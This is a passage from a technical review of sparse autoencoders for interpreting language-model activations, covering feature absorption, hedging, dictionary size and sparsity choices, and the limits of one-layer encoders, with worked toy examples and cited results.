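Zhang and colleagues report that the formula predicted the transition to within 15% in all 30 synthetic settings. That check computes the same two quantities as the formula, but for sampled inputs, so agreement was almost guaranteed. A better test used trained TopK SAEs, which matched the predicted transition to within one active latent in 12 of 16 settings. In the other four, the SAEs kept a shared latent alongside latents for what was specific to each child feature.

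The evidence from a real model is less direct. For Pythia-160M, Zhang and colleagues preregistered the prediction that families of related nouns with a higher threshold would less often share one strongest latent. They required a rank correlation of −0.6 or lower but found +0.41, which they attributed to family size. They then developed a different measure, the gap between how well the SAE's decoder directions match a family's shared direction and how well they match its members' directions. On new families, with family size held constant, this gap's correlation with the threshold was −0.605 at layer 6 and −0.914 at layer 11. Randomly assembled families did not reproduce the result.

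The estimated threshold uses family size in place of the number of active children. With family size held constant, the threshold varies only with how much the members differ. The correlations therefore show that SAE directions lie relatively closer to the shared direction in tightly clustered families. The correlations don't test whether a switch occurs at the predicted penalty, and TopK SAEs have no such penalty.

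### A penalty that looks across inputs

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C²R*, trace absorption to the fact that L1 and TopK count activity separately on each input. Their remedy is a penalty on each latent's activity over a whole batch. For every latent i, it finds the latent j with the most similar decoder direction, and adds

ρ²(‖Zᵢ‖ + ‖Zⱼ‖)

to the loss, averaged over latents. ρ is the cosine between the two directions, or zero if it is negative, and ‖Zᵢ‖ is the square root of the sum of latent i's squared strengths over the batch.

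Because of the square root, a latent that is already active on many inputs adds little to the penalty by firing on a few more. Suppose a batch contains 100 pets, of which 40 are dogs, and every feature has strength 1. The norms sum to 16.3 for the true code (10 + 6.3) and 16.7 for the absorbed code (7.7 + 8.9), so this penalty slightly favours the true code. An L1 penalty would favour absorption, because the strengths sum to 140 for the true code and 117 for the absorbed code. If more than half of the pets were dogs, the penalty on norms would also favour absorption.

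Jin and colleagues give a guarantee with a similar restriction. Their calculation, which leaves out ρ², shows that the norms counteract absorption only after more than a threshold share of the parent's strength has moved to the child's latent. This held for 88.1% of 4,555 absorbed pairs in their SAEs. The median threshold is about 10%, so the norms alone would typically leave roughly a tenth of the parent's strength in the wrong latent. The factor ρ² adds a second pressure, because it disappears only when the two directions are perpendicular or opposed.

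The penalty on similar decoder directions was tested on SAEs with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 100. The base design was Batch TopK, which fixes the average number of active latents per batch. OrtSAE uses a similar penalty without the batch norms. Matryoshka SAEs contain nested smaller dictionaries, each trained to reconstruct the input. The absorption score measures how often a first-letter latent fails to fire because a latent for a specific token fires instead. The fidelity score is 1 if the SAE leaves the language model's output distribution unchanged.

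| SAE | Absorption, Gemma-2-2B | Fidelity, Gemma-2-2B | Absorption, Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch TopK | 0.191 | 0.9621 | 0.147 |
| OrtSAE | 0.082 | 0.9615 | 0.098 |
| Batch TopK with C²R | 0.066 | 0.9628 | 0.041 |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 | 0.9597 | 0.035 |

C²R removed about two thirds of the measured absorption on Gemma with no loss of fidelity. But over five training runs, its confidence interval overlapped with OrtSAE's, so pushing directions apart may account for much of the benefit. The gap between the two methods was wider on Llama, but that comparison used only one run. Matryoshka SAEs had the least absorption on both models, with slightly lower fidelity.

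The automatic interpretability score on Gemma was 0.931 both with and without C²R, even though absorption changed threefold. A method that describes latents from their activating inputs evidently does not detect gaps in a latent.

Reducing absorption does not necessarily improve recovery. If the network's own directions are nearly perpendicular, pushing the learned directions apart helps; otherwise, it distorts them. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their penalty may suppress distinct features whose directions are moderately similar.

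### What an optimal dictionary can leave out

An SAE may have no latent for some feature, which leaves the feature in the residual, the part of the activation vector that the SAE does not reconstruct. Dorrell derives a condition for this too. Let u be the direction of the missing feature, s its strength minus its average strength, and σ² the variance of s. For every latent d, the negated cosine between d's direction and u must lie in the range that λs/σ² covers while d is off.

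A missing feature that is independent of every latent can satisfy this condition. If the feature is rare and has strength 1, its cosine with each latent can be at most about λ, the sparsity penalty, because a latent with a larger cosine would start to fire on it. With a stronger penalty, the SAE can therefore miss features that overlap more with its latents.

If an SAE has a latent for a parent feature but none for its child, the parent latent's direction will shift towards the child's. Suppose an SAE has a latent for "dog" but none for "labrador". On every labrador input, the dog latent is active and the labrador direction is left in the residual. Tilting the dog latent slightly towards "labrador" reduces the error on these inputs in proportion to the tilt, while the added error on other dogs grows only with the square of the tilt. The optimal "dog" direction therefore contains some "labrador",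 even if the network's two directions are perpendicular. This effect is closely related to hedging in SAEs with too few latents. The lack of a labrador latent therefore doesn't show that the dictionary contains nothing about labradors, or that the dog latent's direction represents only dogs in general.

### Common features and pairs of opposite latents

A feature can also fail to get its own latent because it is too common. Dorrell analyzes this for activation vectors that vary along a single direction, so each is just a number. The optimum needs at most two latents, however many are available, and if it needs two, they point in opposite directions.

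When λ is small, the SAE reconstructs almost exactly, so the penalty is proportional to the average distance between the data and the constant offset. This distance is smallest when the offset is the median. If the feature is absent on at least half of the inputs, the median is zero, all other values lie on one side of it, and one latent is enough. If the feature is active on more than half of the inputs, with varying strength, the median is positive. One latent then fires when the feature is stronger than the median, and a second latent, pointing the opposite way, fires when the feature is weaker or absent.

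When an on/off feature is present on 60% of inputs, its median is its full strength, so the offset contains the feature. A single latent in the opposite direction then fires on the 40% of inputs where the feature is absent. Its penalty is a third lower than that of a latent that detects the feature, but its F1 as a detector of the feature is zero.

Dorrell connects the result to a 2025 study by Xiaoqing Sun and colleagues, who found latents in SAEs for Gemma 2 that were active on 10% to 50% of tokens and came in opposite pairs. The pairs disappeared when the SAE allowed negative strengths. The one-dimensional theory explains both the pairs and the upper limit of 50%, although real activation vectors vary in many directions. A researcher who finds two opposite latents should therefore suspect one dense variable before two separate features.

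### Absorbed codes as compressed descriptions

Absorption is arguably not an error. The latents "pet but not dog" and "dog" sort every input into the correct category and reconstruct it as well as the true pair, with fewer active latents. The absorbed code is adequate for compressing activation vectors or detecting dogs, and the two latents together can detect all pets.

Recovering the parent feature requires knowing which latents to combine. This is easy with one parent and one child, but "starts with S" could be spread over the latents for hundreds of words. An explanation of how the network identifies a word's first letter would then have to list all of those latents, even though the network uses a single direction. A sparse code can therefore describe each activation vector with few latents while making the computation that uses the vector longer to describe.

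An absorbed code also doesn't support the claim that the network has a variable for "pet but not dog", or that it lacks a general variable for pets. Dorrell considers a "base64" latent that splits into latents for digits in base64, letters in base64 and base64 that encodes ASCII text. He argues that this split probably doesn't show that networks fail to encode hierarchies, since dictionary learning would split a hierarchy even if the network had one.

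As with features that always occur together, the activation vectors alone can't show which features the network uses. A network with two exclusive categories, p for other pets and p + c for dogs, produces the same vectors as one with a general feature p that adds c for dogs. The networks differ in how later layers use the vector, for example whether some computation reads p on dogs and other pets alike. Chanin and colleagues had evidence of that kind for "short", but getting it required a probe trained on labelled letters as well as the SAE.

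## Dictionary size and the number of active latents

An SAE can learn the wrong features, even with ideal training, if the researcher makes a poor choice of the number of latents (m) or of how many may fire on one input (k, or a sparsity penalty with a similar effect). The researcher has to guess both, because nobody knows the true number of features (M) or how many are active on one input (K).

### One latent for two features

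Ideally, an SAE with too few latents would represent some features exactly and ignore the rest. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) tests this by training an SAE with one latent on data with two features in 50 dimensions. The feature directions, a₁ and a₂, are perpendicular, and both features have strength 1 when present. In the basic case, the features occur independently, feature 1 on 25% of inputs and feature 2 on 20%.

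We can predict the outcome with a short calculation. Suppose the latent fires at strength 1 on exactly the inputs with feature 1. The best constant offset is the average activation vector on all other inputs. The best decoder direction, before scaling to length one, is the average vector on inputs with feature 1 minus that offset:

a₁ + (r₁ − r₀)a₂

Here r₁ is how often feature 2 occurs when feature 1 is present, and r₀ is how often it occurs when feature 1 is absent.

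| Relation | r₁ | r₀ | r₁ − r₀ | What the SAE learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | a₁ alone, with 0.2a₂ in the offset |
| Nested (2 never without 1) | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | About a quarter as much a₂ as a₁ |
| Positively correlated | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | Some a₂ with a weak L1 penalty, none with a strong one |
| Negatively correlated | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 | A negative amount of a₂ |

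In the nested case, letting the strength vary between inputs raises the predicted amount from 0.2 to 0.24, which agrees with the experiment.

Chanin and colleagues call this mixing feature hedging. It happens because the squared reconstruction error is lower when one latent covers both features roughly than when it covers one exactly. A strong sparsity penalty prevents hedging only when the features are positively correlated, because a latent that contains some a₂ then also fires on inputs with feature 2 alone, which increases the penalty. With nested features, feature 2 never occurs alone. With negative correlation, the latent contains a negative component of a₂, which makes it fire less, so the penalty doesn't discourage hedging. With a second latent, the SAE learned both correlated features correctly.

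They also looked for hedging in real models by training an SAE, adding 64 latents, and continuing to train both the original and the extended version. If the old latents had been hedging, they should lose the directions that the new latents take over. On Gemma-2-2B, the old latents' decoder directions changed more along those of the new latents than along random directions. This held at every width from 128 to 65,536 latents, though the effect was much smaller in wide SAEs. In one example, a new latent for CSS stylesheets took part of its direction from a latent for "rel", an HTML attribute used to link stylesheets.

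Random directions are a weak baseline here. Real activation vectors vary more along some directions than others, so any drift between two training runs would probably align better with the directions new latents tend to occupy than with random ones. The decline in hedging as width increases is therefore more convincing than the amount of hedging at any one width.

Matryoshka SAEs had the least absorption in Jin and colleagues' comparison, but they also hedge, because their inner dictionaries are narrow SAEs. Hedging adds some of a child feature's direction to the parent's encoder, while absorption subtracts some. Chanin and colleagues therefore gave the inner dictionaries less weight in the loss. In a toy model with one parent and three children, a weight of 0.25 made the two errors nearly cancel. Chanin and colleagues also show that a single weight cannot always balance the errors for every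 feature.

### Common features in a small dictionary

Peng and colleagues reach a conclusion that seems to contradict hedging. Their recovery principle (Theorem 2) states that an SAE with fewer latents than there are features still recovers the most common ones, in both direction and activation. It assumes the following:

- **Sparsity.** Exactly K features are active on every input, and the SAE may use up to K latents.
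- **Fit.** The dictionary does not shrink sparse vectors too much, and its squared error is within a constant factor of the best possible for its width.
- **Separation.** For any two features, each occurs without the other on at least a fixed share of its inputs.
- **Variety.** The strengths of the active features vary continuously, and no combination of strengths is far more likely than another.
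- **Prevalence.** The feature's probability pᵢ is at least C·T(m), where T(m) is the total probability of all features beyond the m most common.

The constant C does not depend on m or M. The proof shows that an accurate dictionary must use nearly the same subspace as the true one for each frequent set of features. Intersecting these subspaces then gives the individual directions.

The conflict depends on how common the missing features are and how exact the recovery has to be. Correlation between features doesn't explain it, because the theorem allows correlated features. In the nested example, the latent has a cosine of 0.97 with a₁ and fires on exactly the right inputs, so with a threshold of η = 0.9 it counts as recovering feature 1, even though it hedges.

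The same example shows why the theorem compares pᵢ with T(m). The example breaks the separation condition, but we can calculate its error exactly. The tilt depends only on the share of feature 1's inputs that also contain feature 2, which is T(1)/p₁. The cosine exceeds 0.9 only if feature 1 is at least 2.6 times as common as the missing feature, and exceeds 0.99 only if it is about eight times as common. Hedging therefore shrinks as the missing features become rarer, but it doesn't disappear.

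The prevalence condition is very hard to meet in language models. T(m) is also the average number of active features that are not among the m most common. Unless C is below 1, no feature can satisfy the condition when T(m) exceeds 1, because no probability exceeds 1. With 40 active features per input, the m most common would therefore have to account for at least 39 of them. Even when the condition holds, the guaranteed number of features grows slowly with the SAE's width. If the probability of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i², this number grows with √m, so making the SAE 256 times as wide guarantees only 16 times as many features. Peng and colleagues found that SAEs trained on simulated data recovered a much larger share of features than the theorem guarantees.

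Their Theorem 3 covers families of one parent and two children, where exactly one child is active whenever the parent is. It requires three latents per family, and guarantees that the SAE recovers the activations of all three features if the family is common enough compared with the families that don't fit. The strengths of parent and child must vary independently enough that one latent cannot represent both. The SAE therefore needs two active latents for each active family, and a smaller k would favour absorption.

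### Tests at nine widths

Peng and colleagues tested three predictions of the theory on two embedding models, Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents, doubling the width each time and raising k in steps from 32 to 128.

If small SAEs recover the most common features, larger SAEs should contain the same features. Peng and colleagues matched latents one to one, requiring a cosine of at least 0.7. In the SAEs with 4,096 latents, 72.6% (Gemini) and 69.4% (Nemotron) of the directions had a match in every larger SAE. When they compared the latents' activations, also requiring a correlation of 0.7, the shares were 59.7% and 66.4%. Features that fired more often were more likely to persist, as the theory predicts. The main results also held with k fixed at 128.

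SAEs trained on different texts should share the features that are common in both. Across five training sets, including one built from Wikipedia data and one without it, pairs of SAEs with 16,384 latents shared 26% to 59% of their directions. For comparison, principal component analysis (PCA), which finds perpendicular directions of greatest variance, gave matches of at most 15%, with a median of 1%.

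The theory also predicts that parent features lost to splitting will return in wider SAEs. Peng and colleagues tested this on labelled hierarchies of word prefixes, places and species. Average F1 at every level was highest in SAEs with 65,536 or 131,072 latents. The table gives the recall of the Gemini latents that best detect the prefix "a" on texts with each of three longer prefixes.

| Latents | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
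|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| 2,048 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 131,072 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

Peng and colleagues explain this with "molecules", latents whose directions combine several true features. If an SAE has only one latent for a parent feature and its children, that latent learns a mixture that fires on the whole family. If it has one latent per child, each latent combines the parent with one child, so none fires on the whole family. If it has enough latents for the parent and every child, it can separate the parent from the children.

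However, the dip in recall disappeared when the smaller SAEs had the same k as the largest. The main cause was therefore probably too few active latents, rather than too few latents overall. A researcher who sees a feature split in a wider SAE should try raising k before concluding that the network lacks the general feature.

### What a match between two SAEs shows

A direction that two SAEs both learn may still be wrong, because SAEs with the same objective can merge or absorb the same features. More data would then make the SAEs agree more closely without correcting the error.

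Some of Peng and colleagues' own molecules also pass a cosine threshold of 0.7. One latent in the 2,048-latent SAE has a weight of 0.85 on the "ab" direction and 0.36 on "a". These two directions are nearly perpendicular in the largest SAE, so the latent easily passes as a match for "ab", although it has absorbed part of the parent, "a". The same SAE's latent for "a" would also pass, although it does not activate on most "ab" texts. Requiring latents to match in both direction and activation would exclude more of these cases.

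PCA is an easy baseline to beat. Its directions must be perpendicular, and each one depends on the variance of the whole dataset, so even a small change in the texts can rotate them. PCA's low match rate shows that the overlap between SAEs isn't a trivial consequence of similar data, but not whether the shared directions come from the network's own features or from frequent combinations of them.

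Disagreement between SAEs is ambiguous too. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) found that SAEs with about 131,000 latents, trained on part of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features when they differed only in random seed. This is consistent with the 70% persistence at width 4,096, because a wide SAE has many more latents for rare features, which the recovery principle does not cover. If M is much larger than m, two SAEs could also find different true features.

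Agreement between different networks rules out more explanations. Peng and colleagues compared the largest SAEs for Gemini and Nemotron and found that about 11,000 latents in each dictionary (8%) had activations that correlated at 0.7 or higher with those of a latent in the other. These included latents for trade tariffs and for milkvetch, a plant. A quirk of one network or one training run is unlikely to produce the same firing pattern in both. But the SAEs were given activations from the same texts, so such a latent could still represent a combination of features that often occur together.

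### One latent for every ray

Dorrell considers an SAE with an ideal encoder, an L1 penalty and far more latents than it needs. Suppose two latents with different directions w₁ and w₂ fire on an input with strengths z₁ and z₂. A spare latent pointing along z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ could give the same reconstruction alone. Its strength would be the length of that sum, which is less than z₁ + z₂, so the penalty would fall.

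If latents are unlimited, an optimal dictionary can therefore give every input its own latent, although inputs on the same ray from the constant offset can share one. When λ is very small, the offset is the geometric median, the point with the smallest average distance to the data. Inputs within a distance λ of the offset need no latent. Dorrell confirmed this on cross-shaped data, for which an SAE with 30 latents used only four.

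He also derives a test for when extra latents stop helping. If a dictionary is locally optimal and its residual on every input has length at most λ, no dictionary of any width does better. When two perpendicular features are active together and each has its own latent, the penalty lowers both strengths by λ. The residual then has length √2·λ, so an extra latent would always help. A latent for the exact combination leaves a residual of length λ, which passes the test. But if the strengths vary, each ratio between them gives a different direction and needs its own latent.

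The 8 billion vectors that Bricken and colleagues used probably lie on nearly 8 billion rays, so no real SAE comes close to this limit. But the limit shows that the L1 objective keeps rewarding finer distinctions even after every true feature has a latent.

Peng and colleagues predict that wider SAEs recover more true features, but under different assumptions. Their loss has no sparsity penalty, so replacing two active latents with one doesn't lower it as long as at most K fire. If K is at least 2, their definition of a dictionary also rules out having latents for a, b and (a + b)/√2 together, because the three directions can cancel. Real SAEs don't have this restriction. Their theorem also applies only while the number of latents, m, is smaller than the number of true features, M, and nobody knows whether these models have more than 131,072 features.

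### Features with more than one dimension

The discussion so far assumes that each feature has a single direction, but some features may occupy a plane or a larger subspace. In the language model Mistral-7B, for example, the activation vectors for the twelve months form a ring in calendar order, and moving a vector around the ring changes which months the model predicts. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) prove in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* that an SAE may need a great many latents to represent a multidimensional feature like this.

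Suppose a feature occupies n dimensions and at most k latents may reconstruct it on any input, with k smaller than n. To reconstruct all its vectors of length t with an error of at most ε, the SAE needs at least

C(t/ε)^((n−k)/k)

latents. The vectors must fill at least a small cone in the n-dimensional space, and C depends on n, k and the size of the cone. The bound follows from a counting argument. Each set of k latents can reach only vectors close to a k-dimensional subspace, and the share of the cone that it covers shrinks in proportion to ε^(n−k). N latents form at most about Nᵏ such sets, so N must grow as ε shrinks.

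If only one latent can be active at a time, the SAE needs 32 latents to reconstruct a full ring with an error below 10% of the ring's radius, and 315 to keep the error below 1%. If two can be active at once, four latents are enough to reconstruct the ring exactly, one for each direction along two perpendicular axes.

The bound therefore matters only when fewer active latents are available for the feature than it has dimensions. With k = 40, an SAE could easily use two for the months, unless it uses all 40 for other features on the same inputs. Dalili and Mahdavi extend the bound to inputs with several active features, but only when the number of active features is within Donoho and Elad's limit, which was three for typical random directions.

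An L1 penalty encourages splitting even with no limit on how many latents can fire. Suppose the SAE has one latent for each axis of the n-dimensional space. The penalty lowers each active latent's strength by λ, leaving a residual of length λ√n when all n latents fire. An extra latent along the diagonal can then lower the loss, for the same reason as in Dorrell's test. The result assumes that λ is below t/√n, and Dalili and Mahdavi note that it doesn't apply to TopK.

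Their alternative, SASA, replaces each latent with a group of directions and limits how many groups are active. In Mistral-7B, they selected 77 ordinary latents but only 8 groups that responded to the names of months, and the main group contained the complete ring. A group can represent more than a single latent can, so fewer groups should be needed. SASA also reduced absorption on GPT-2 and Mistral-7B, but at matched budgets on GPT-2 it reconstructed the activation vectors less accurately.

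A ring doesn't prove that the network has a two-dimensional feature. Peng and colleagues argue that one-dimensional features can produce such shapes if their strengths are correlated, and they show small sets of latents that reproduce curved arrangements of dates and colours. Twelve latents for twelve months might be fragments of one feature or twelve separate features. If the feature is two-dimensional, it makes little sense to ask whether a latent has recovered its direction, because any two perpendicular axes in the plane describe it equally well.

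### Too few active latents

Even an SAE with exactly one latent per feature can hedge if k is too small. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained SAEs with five latents on five perpendicular features. Each feature was present on 40% of inputs, so two were active per input on average, and feature 0 was correlated with each of the other four. They used BatchTopK, which fixes only the average number of active latents, so k need not be a whole number.

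With an average of two active latents, the SAE learned all five directions. With an average of 1.8, it moved away from the correct solution even though training started there. The latents for features 1 to 4 each gained a component of feature 0's direction, with the same sign as that feature's correlation with feature 0. Without correlation, the latents did not mix features. Below an average of 1.7, the latents bore almost no resemblance to the true features.

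Their Theorem F.2 explains why the correct dictionary is unstable. If features i and j are both active on an input, with strengths zᵢ and zⱼ, but a TopK gate has turned latent j off, then tilting latent i towards feature j by a small amount δ lowers the squared error on that input by about 2δzᵢzⱼ. On all other inputs, the error rises only in proportion to δ². The correct dictionary therefore isn't even a local minimum if any input has more than k active features.

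The theorem omits the constant offset, so it predicts positive mixing even between independent or negatively correlated features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that the sign of the product zᵢzⱼ explains the negative mixing in their experiments, but this product is never negative. The offset is a more likely explanation. It already supplies the average amount of feature j that the latents leave out, so latent i helps only by correcting for inputs with more or less than that average.

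Another problem with an ordinary TopK gate is that it applies the same k to every input. If the five features were independent, 32% of inputs would have at least three active, so k = 2 would still cause mixing even though it equals the true average. Raising k to 5 would avoid this but allow too many active latents on most inputs.

These errors affect comparisons between SAEs. Researchers often plot reconstruction error against the number of active latents and prefer the SAE with the lower error. In a larger toy model, with 50 features and about 11 active on average, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained an SAE limited to five active latents. Its squared error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary under the same limit. A researcher relying on this comparison would reject the correct dictionary.

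### Too many active latents

When k is too large, a wrong dictionary may have as low a reconstruction error as the correct one. For example, the three mixed latents described earlier reconstructed every singleton exactly only because two of them could fire at once.

In the 50-feature model, an SAE with 18 active latents also learned mixed directions, but many of its latents were still correct. With five active latents, every latent was affected. In this example, overestimating k did less harm than underestimating it.

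The right k also depends on the width. For an SAE with 25 latents on the same data, the best average k was around 7.6, which is how many of the 25 most common features are active on a typical input. Even at that value the latents hedged, because the other 25 features had no latents of their own. So choosing k well can't make up for a dictionary that is too small.

### Looking for a suitable k without ground truth

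If two latents each mix in some of the same third feature, their decoder directions become more alike. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore propose training SAEs with different values of k and comparing the average absolute cosine between pairs of decoder directions. In the 50-feature model, this average was lowest at the true value of 11.

They applied the method to SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. The average cosine rose sharply below about 200 active latents in layer 5 of Gemma and layer 7 of Llama. In both layers, small classifiers that used only a few latents to detect known concepts also performed best at about 200. Most public SAEs in their survey had fewer than 100 active latents, so many of them may contain mixed directions. The classifiers support this conclusion independently of the cosines, but they measure how useful the latents are rather than recovery.

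The method is better at ruling out a very small k than at finding the best k. In layer 5 of Gemma, the average cosine hardly changed over a wide range of k above 200. A low average also doesn't prove that the directions are correct. If an SAE replaced the perpendicular features a and b with (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2, the new directions would also be perpendicular, and the average would not change. As with Jin and colleagues' penalty, a low average may be a distortion if the network's own directions overlap.

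A single k may not suit all latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso projected activation vectors from layer 12 of Gemma onto the decoder directions of SAEs with different values of k. At 750 active latents, most projections were closer to zero than at 200, a sign of less mixing, but a separate group were very large. They suspect that 750 was too many for some latents and too few for others. JumpReLU SAEs, which learn a separate threshold for each latent, performed much better than BatchTopK SAEs with this many active latents. In the 50-feature model, JumpReLU SAEs also settled near the correct 11 active latents over a wide range of sparsity penalties.

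## What a one-layer encoder can and cannot detect

Even with a suitable width and a perfectly learned dictionary, an SAE's encoder must still select which latents to turn on. An ideal sparse coder would search over all possible codes for each activation vector. A latent's oracle gate is the on/off rule this coder would use for it. A standard SAE encoder computes a pre-activation, w·x + b, for each latent without searching. A ReLU latent fires when its pre-activation is positive, so the inputs that activate it fill a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary. The same is true of JumpReLU, because its threshold only shifts the boundary.

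According to *Feature Recovery Requires Structured Event Regimes in Sparse Reconstruction*, the error that a one-ReLU encoder adds to the SAE's other errors depends on how closely a half-space can approximate the oracle gate. The oracle gate can also be wrong about a feature. With an absorbed dictionary, for example, even an ideal coder leaves the parent's latent off when the child is present. We can separate the encoder's mistakes from such cases by assuming that the dictionary is correct.

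### Gates for rays in a plane

Take the three colours at 120°, and let latent i fire when aᵢ·x > 0. As before, these gates are correct on every singleton. If colours 1 and 2 are both active, the pre-activations are

a₁·x = z₁ − z₂/2

a₂·x = z₂ − z₁/2

a₃·x = −(z₁ + z₂)/2

Latent 3 correctly stays off. Latents 1 and 2 both fire only if the two strengths differ by less than a factor of two.

A half-plane is the wrong shape for this task. Every point in the plane that isn't on a ray lies between two colour directions, and an ideal coder turns on the latents for those two colours. Latent 1 should therefore fire in both of the 120° sectors next to its ray, a total of 240°. Its half-plane spans only 180° and misses 30° on each side, where colour 1 is much weaker than the other colour. A positive bias would recover some of these inputs, but latent 1 would then also fire on weak singletons of the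 other colours.

The same reasoning applies to any number n of evenly spaced rays if the ideal coder always uses neighbouring rays, as the code with the lowest L1 penalty does. The oracle gate then spans 720°/n, which is 240° for three rays, 180° for four and 144° for five. It is exactly a half-plane only with four rays, which form two pairs of opposite directions.

For the five rays, no half-plane through the origin contains one ray and excludes the rest, because the gap between the ray's two neighbours is 144°. With a threshold of zero, a latent aligned with one ray also fires on singletons of both neighbours. A neighbour of strength 1 gives it a pre-activation of 0.309, so raising the threshold to 0.309 makes the gate correct on all singletons of strength 1. But a neighbour of strength 2 gives a pre-activation of 0.618, so the latent fires on it. A threshold of 0.7 would work for strengths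 1 and 2, but the latent would not fire on its own feature at strength 0.5. No single threshold works for strengths that vary by more than a factor of 3.2.

A TopK gate with k = 1 is correct on singletons of any strength, because it compares the latents with each other. The table shows what all five latents do under each kind of gate.

| Gate | One ray, strength 1 | One ray, strength 2 | Two neighbouring rays, both strength 1 |
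|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold 0 | Two false latents | Two false latents | Correct |
| Threshold 0.309 | Correct | Two false latents | Correct |
| TopK, k = 1 | Correct | Correct | One latent missing |
| TopK, k = 2 | One false latent | One false latent | Correct |

Two of these gates work on singletons of strength 1, but each fails in another column, so success on singletons of one strength doesn't validate a gate. TopK with k = 2 selects the right pair of neighbouring rays whatever their strengths, but it always adds a false latent to a singleton. Even when it selects the right latents, it gets their strengths wrong. On the pair in the table, both fire at 1.31.

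The three colours are the smallest interesting case of a regular simplex, which has d + 1 directions in d dimensions, with a cosine of −1/d between any two. In any regular simplex, the zero-threshold gate never fires on an absent feature, and it misses a present feature only if its strength is at most 1/d of the combined strength of the others. In 768 dimensions, with 40 features active at strength 1, the latent for each active feature has a pre-activation of 0.95. The gate is nearly perfect, but the simplex holds only 769 features.

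### When a flat boundary is enough

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, show that a single ReLU latent can separate the activation vectors that contain a feature from those that don't if and only if the convex hulls of the two sets don't meet. A set's convex hull consists of all weighted averages of its vectors, and here the hull of the vectors without the feature includes its boundary.

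Suppose the strengths for the five rays are 1 or 4. Ray 1's two neighbours average to 1.24r₁ at strength 4 and 0.31r₁ at strength 1. The vector r₁ lies between these two points, so it is in the convex hull of the inputs without feature 1. Therefore, no half-space can detect feature 1 correctly.

Several latents together can detect some features that a single latent can't. By the theorem for groups, latents that must all fire can detect a feature if the convex hull of the inputs with the feature stays clear of the inputs without it. The 144° region of the five-ray oracle gate is the overlap of two half-planes, so two latents are enough. The 240° region for a colour isn't convex, so no group of latents that must all fire can represent it. A researcher would need a rule such as "colour 1 is present if either of these latents fires". These results concern what an encoder could represent, but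 training may not find such an encoder.

### Two features that explain the same evidence

Noise makes the encoder's task harder, because the best a detector can then do is compute the probability that each feature is present. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*, analyse independent on/off features with Gaussian noise added to their sum. They prove that if a feature's direction is neither perpendicular nor parallel to that of some other feature, no function of a single projection w·x + b gives, for every x, the exact probability that the feature is present.

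With two features, φ₁ and φ₂, the reason is easy to see. Let p₁ be the probability of feature 2, given x, if feature 1 is present, and p₀ the same probability if feature 1 is absent. The log-odds of feature 1 then rise fastest in the direction

φ₁ − (p₀ − p₁)φ₂

If the evidence for or against feature 2 is overwhelming, p₀ and p₁ are almost equal, and this direction is φ₁. If the evidence is ambiguous and the two feature directions have a positive inner product, p₀ is larger than p₁, because feature 1 accounts for part of what looked like feature 2, and the direction tilts away from φ₂. A function of one projection can change only along w, so it cannot match this change in direction. The argument fails when the feature directions are perpendicular, because p₀ then always equals p₁, and when they are parallel, because the direction then stays along φ₁ even if p₀ and p₁ differ.

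Statisticians call this effect explaining away. In Vafaii and colleagues' example, a wet lawn suggests either rain or a sprinkler. A wet roof isn't direct evidence about the sprinkler, but it makes rain more likely, so the sprinkler is less needed to explain the wet lawn. How much the roof matters depends on how wet the lawn is, so a fixed weighting of the two observations can't give the right answer in every case.

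The proposition covers ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs, and BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs that use a fixed threshold after training. It doesn't cover ordinary TopK, where whether a latent fires depends on all the other pre-activations. In a randomly chosen dictionary, practically every feature overlaps with another, so the proposition applies. But it only rules out an exact match. If two features overlap very little, the tilt is also tiny, and a one-layer gate may make the right on/off decision on nearly every real input. This is harder when many small overlaps add up.

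### The amortisation gap

An SAE encoder amortises inference by replacing a separate search for each input with one fast function learned in training. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, study the resulting amortisation gap, which is the difference between the best codes the encoder can give and the optimal sparse codes. For the colours with strengths (2, 1, 0), the simple encoder's code had a loss of 0.90 and the true code 0.30, so the gap on that input is at least 0.60. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) notes that the gap closes only if the encoder is both expressive enough and trained well enough to return an optimal code for each activation vector. A large gap in a trained SAE could therefore reflect poor training as well as a limited architecture.

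O'Neill and colleagues prove that an encoder made of one linear map and one simple nonlinearity cannot recover the features for every input, even where sparse coding can. The architecture alone therefore guarantees a gap between the two methods. Their theorem assumes more features than dimensions, up to K active features with K at least 2, and a dictionary that satisfies the restricted isometry property.

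The colours again show why. If at most two are active, the exact strength of colour 1 is

z₁ = max(0, x₁ + |x₂|/√3)

where x₁ and x₂ are the two entries of the activation vector. A ReLU encoder can supply the outer maximum, but it has no way to compute the absolute value first. A second hidden layer solves the problem. The first layer computes the positive and negative parts of x₁ and x₂, and the second combines them.

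Bamberger, Heckel and Krahmer (2023), in *Approximating Positive Homogeneous Functions with Scale Invariant Neural Networks*, prove that if the dictionary satisfies the restricted isometry property, some ReLU network with two hidden layers recovers all sufficiently sparse codes to any desired relative accuracy, at every scale. Noise in the activation vector adds an error proportional to the size of the noise. The proof doesn't construct the network or give the required width.

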